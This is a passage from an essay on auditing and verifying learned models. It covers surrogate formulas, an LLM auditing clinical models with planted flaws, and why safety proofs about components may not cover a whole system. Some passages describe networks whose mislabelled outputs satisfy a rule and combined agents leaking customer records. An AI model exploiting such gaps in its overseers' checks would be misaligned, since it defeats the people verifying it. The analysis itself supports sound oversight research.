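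*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these don't reproduce how the experts reached their judgements either. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. This is good evidence that such explanations help doctors, who look at every case and can overrule the system. It is less relevant to an engineer who signs off a robot once and never sees its individual decisions. For that engineer, a rare failure is what makes the difference, so a formula that smooths it away fails Sullivan's test.

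*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining and validating explanations instead of abandoning them. Liu and Yang (2026) give an example of validation in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit inputs and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It also wrote surrogates that matched the models with an average *R*² of 0.976.

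The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real but small, and 15% did not appear in the network at all. But a program can test each problem the surrogate suggests by querying the network again, so the evidence comes from the network itself. This removes much of Rudin's worry about not knowing which explanations to trust.

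The result covers only large flaws of kinds named in the prompt. A script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. Each underestimated group contained at least 6% of the patients, and the audits missed only one flaw, the smallest reversal of a risk factor. If a flaw of the same size had affected one patient in a thousand, a surrogate that ignored it would have lost only about 0.001 of its *R*², assuming that the model's scores had a variance of about 1.

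### When several formulas fit equally well

Suppose the robot's logs contain clearances *s* up to 1 metre, and the learned reward looks like sin(*s*) over that range. The formula 1.3 tanh(*s*/1.3) differs from sin(*s*) by less than 0.006 there. But sin(*s*) starts falling at about 1.57 metres, while the tanh formula never falls, so at 3 metres the sine gives 0.14 and the tanh formula gives 1.27.

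A search whose grammar allows only monotone formulas could return the tanh formula but never the sine. The proof that the formula is monotone would be valid, but it would follow from the grammar and provide no evidence about what the network does beyond 1 metre. Even within the logged range, the evidence about the network comes from how well the formula fits. An auditor should therefore run the search with and without the monotone restriction. If the formula from the unrestricted search fits much better, the network probably isn't monotone.

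This ambiguity is common. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls it the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate surrogates give conflicting explanations of the same system. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) repeats a warning that models fitted to exactly the same data make different predictions when they extrapolate. Califano and Ciambella's ten rubber formulas were all convex, yet they diverged enormously outside the measured range. A deployed formula at least has known behaviour outside that range, even if that behaviour is wrong.

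### Too long to read, or about nothing in particular

Liu and Yang's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and an analyst's version with 42 terms was less faithful, with an *R*² of 0.959. Short formulas can lose far more accuracy. Dhar and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete and report an *R*² of 0.84 for a network and 0.10 for a formula fitted directly to the data, although their search was brief. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. Program length and running time are only rough measures of readability.

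A verifier may handle a 128-term formula that a person can't follow, so a long formula can still be useful for proving properties. But someone has to decide whether the proved property is the right one, and that is harder when nobody can follow the formula.

Short formulas can be unreadable too, if their inputs have no meaning to the reader. An overseer would learn nothing about a language model's behaviour from a proof that one of the formulas for its layers is monotone in its third input.

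Inputs with familiar names can be worse, because the name may be wrong. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a driving system in which a neural network reports red lights and pedestrians, and a logical rule makes the car stop for either. The network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops in both cases. The car always stops when it should, and the rule holds. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians. A proof about a rule that uses the word "pedestrian" covers whatever the network reports as a pedestrian, which may not match the actual pedestrians.

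### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

An overseer who replaces components one at a time may end up with a proof about each component but no proof about the whole system. Suppose a dynamics formula predicts a position *p* = *x*², and a cost formula is (*p* − 1)². Both are convex, and a grammar could certify each separately. Combining them gives (*x*² − 1)², the cost with a hump at the pillar, which is not convex. The composition rule requires the cost never to decrease as *p* grows, and checking either formula alone would not reveal that this condition is unmet.

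The problem extends beyond convexity. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it together when the goal requires a combination of abilities. For instance, leaking customer records requires both access to the records and a way to send them out. The mathematics is deliberately simple, and the paper focuses on developers who approve components separately and then connect them.

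*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) measured how often this happens when developers update the software around an AI agent. It tested sets of three updates that had proved safe individually and in pairs. Applying all three together caused a safety violation in 15 of 138 sets on one benchmark and 3 of 578 on another.

Proofs about the parts of a system combine into a proof about the whole if each part has a suitable contract. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give each component a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. They then prove an invariant for each component, much like "there is enough room to stop" under the braking rule. Together, these invariants form an invariant for the whole system, so its safety follows without a separate proof. In two case studies,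 this was more efficient than searching for a single invariant for the whole system.

For the robot, the policy's contract might assume that the measured distance is within 5 centimetres of the truth. If the sensor's contract guarantees only 10 centimetres, the robot can hit the shelf even though each part meets its own contract. Comparing the contracts reveals the mismatch. If a camera and a neural network replace the sensor, someone has to prove an error limit for the network before the policy's proof applies. Marra and colleagues say that finding the conditions under which guarantees on components extend to a complete system is an open research problem. A contract also assumes that the parts interact only in the stated ways, which is false if an old neural controller can bypass the verified one.
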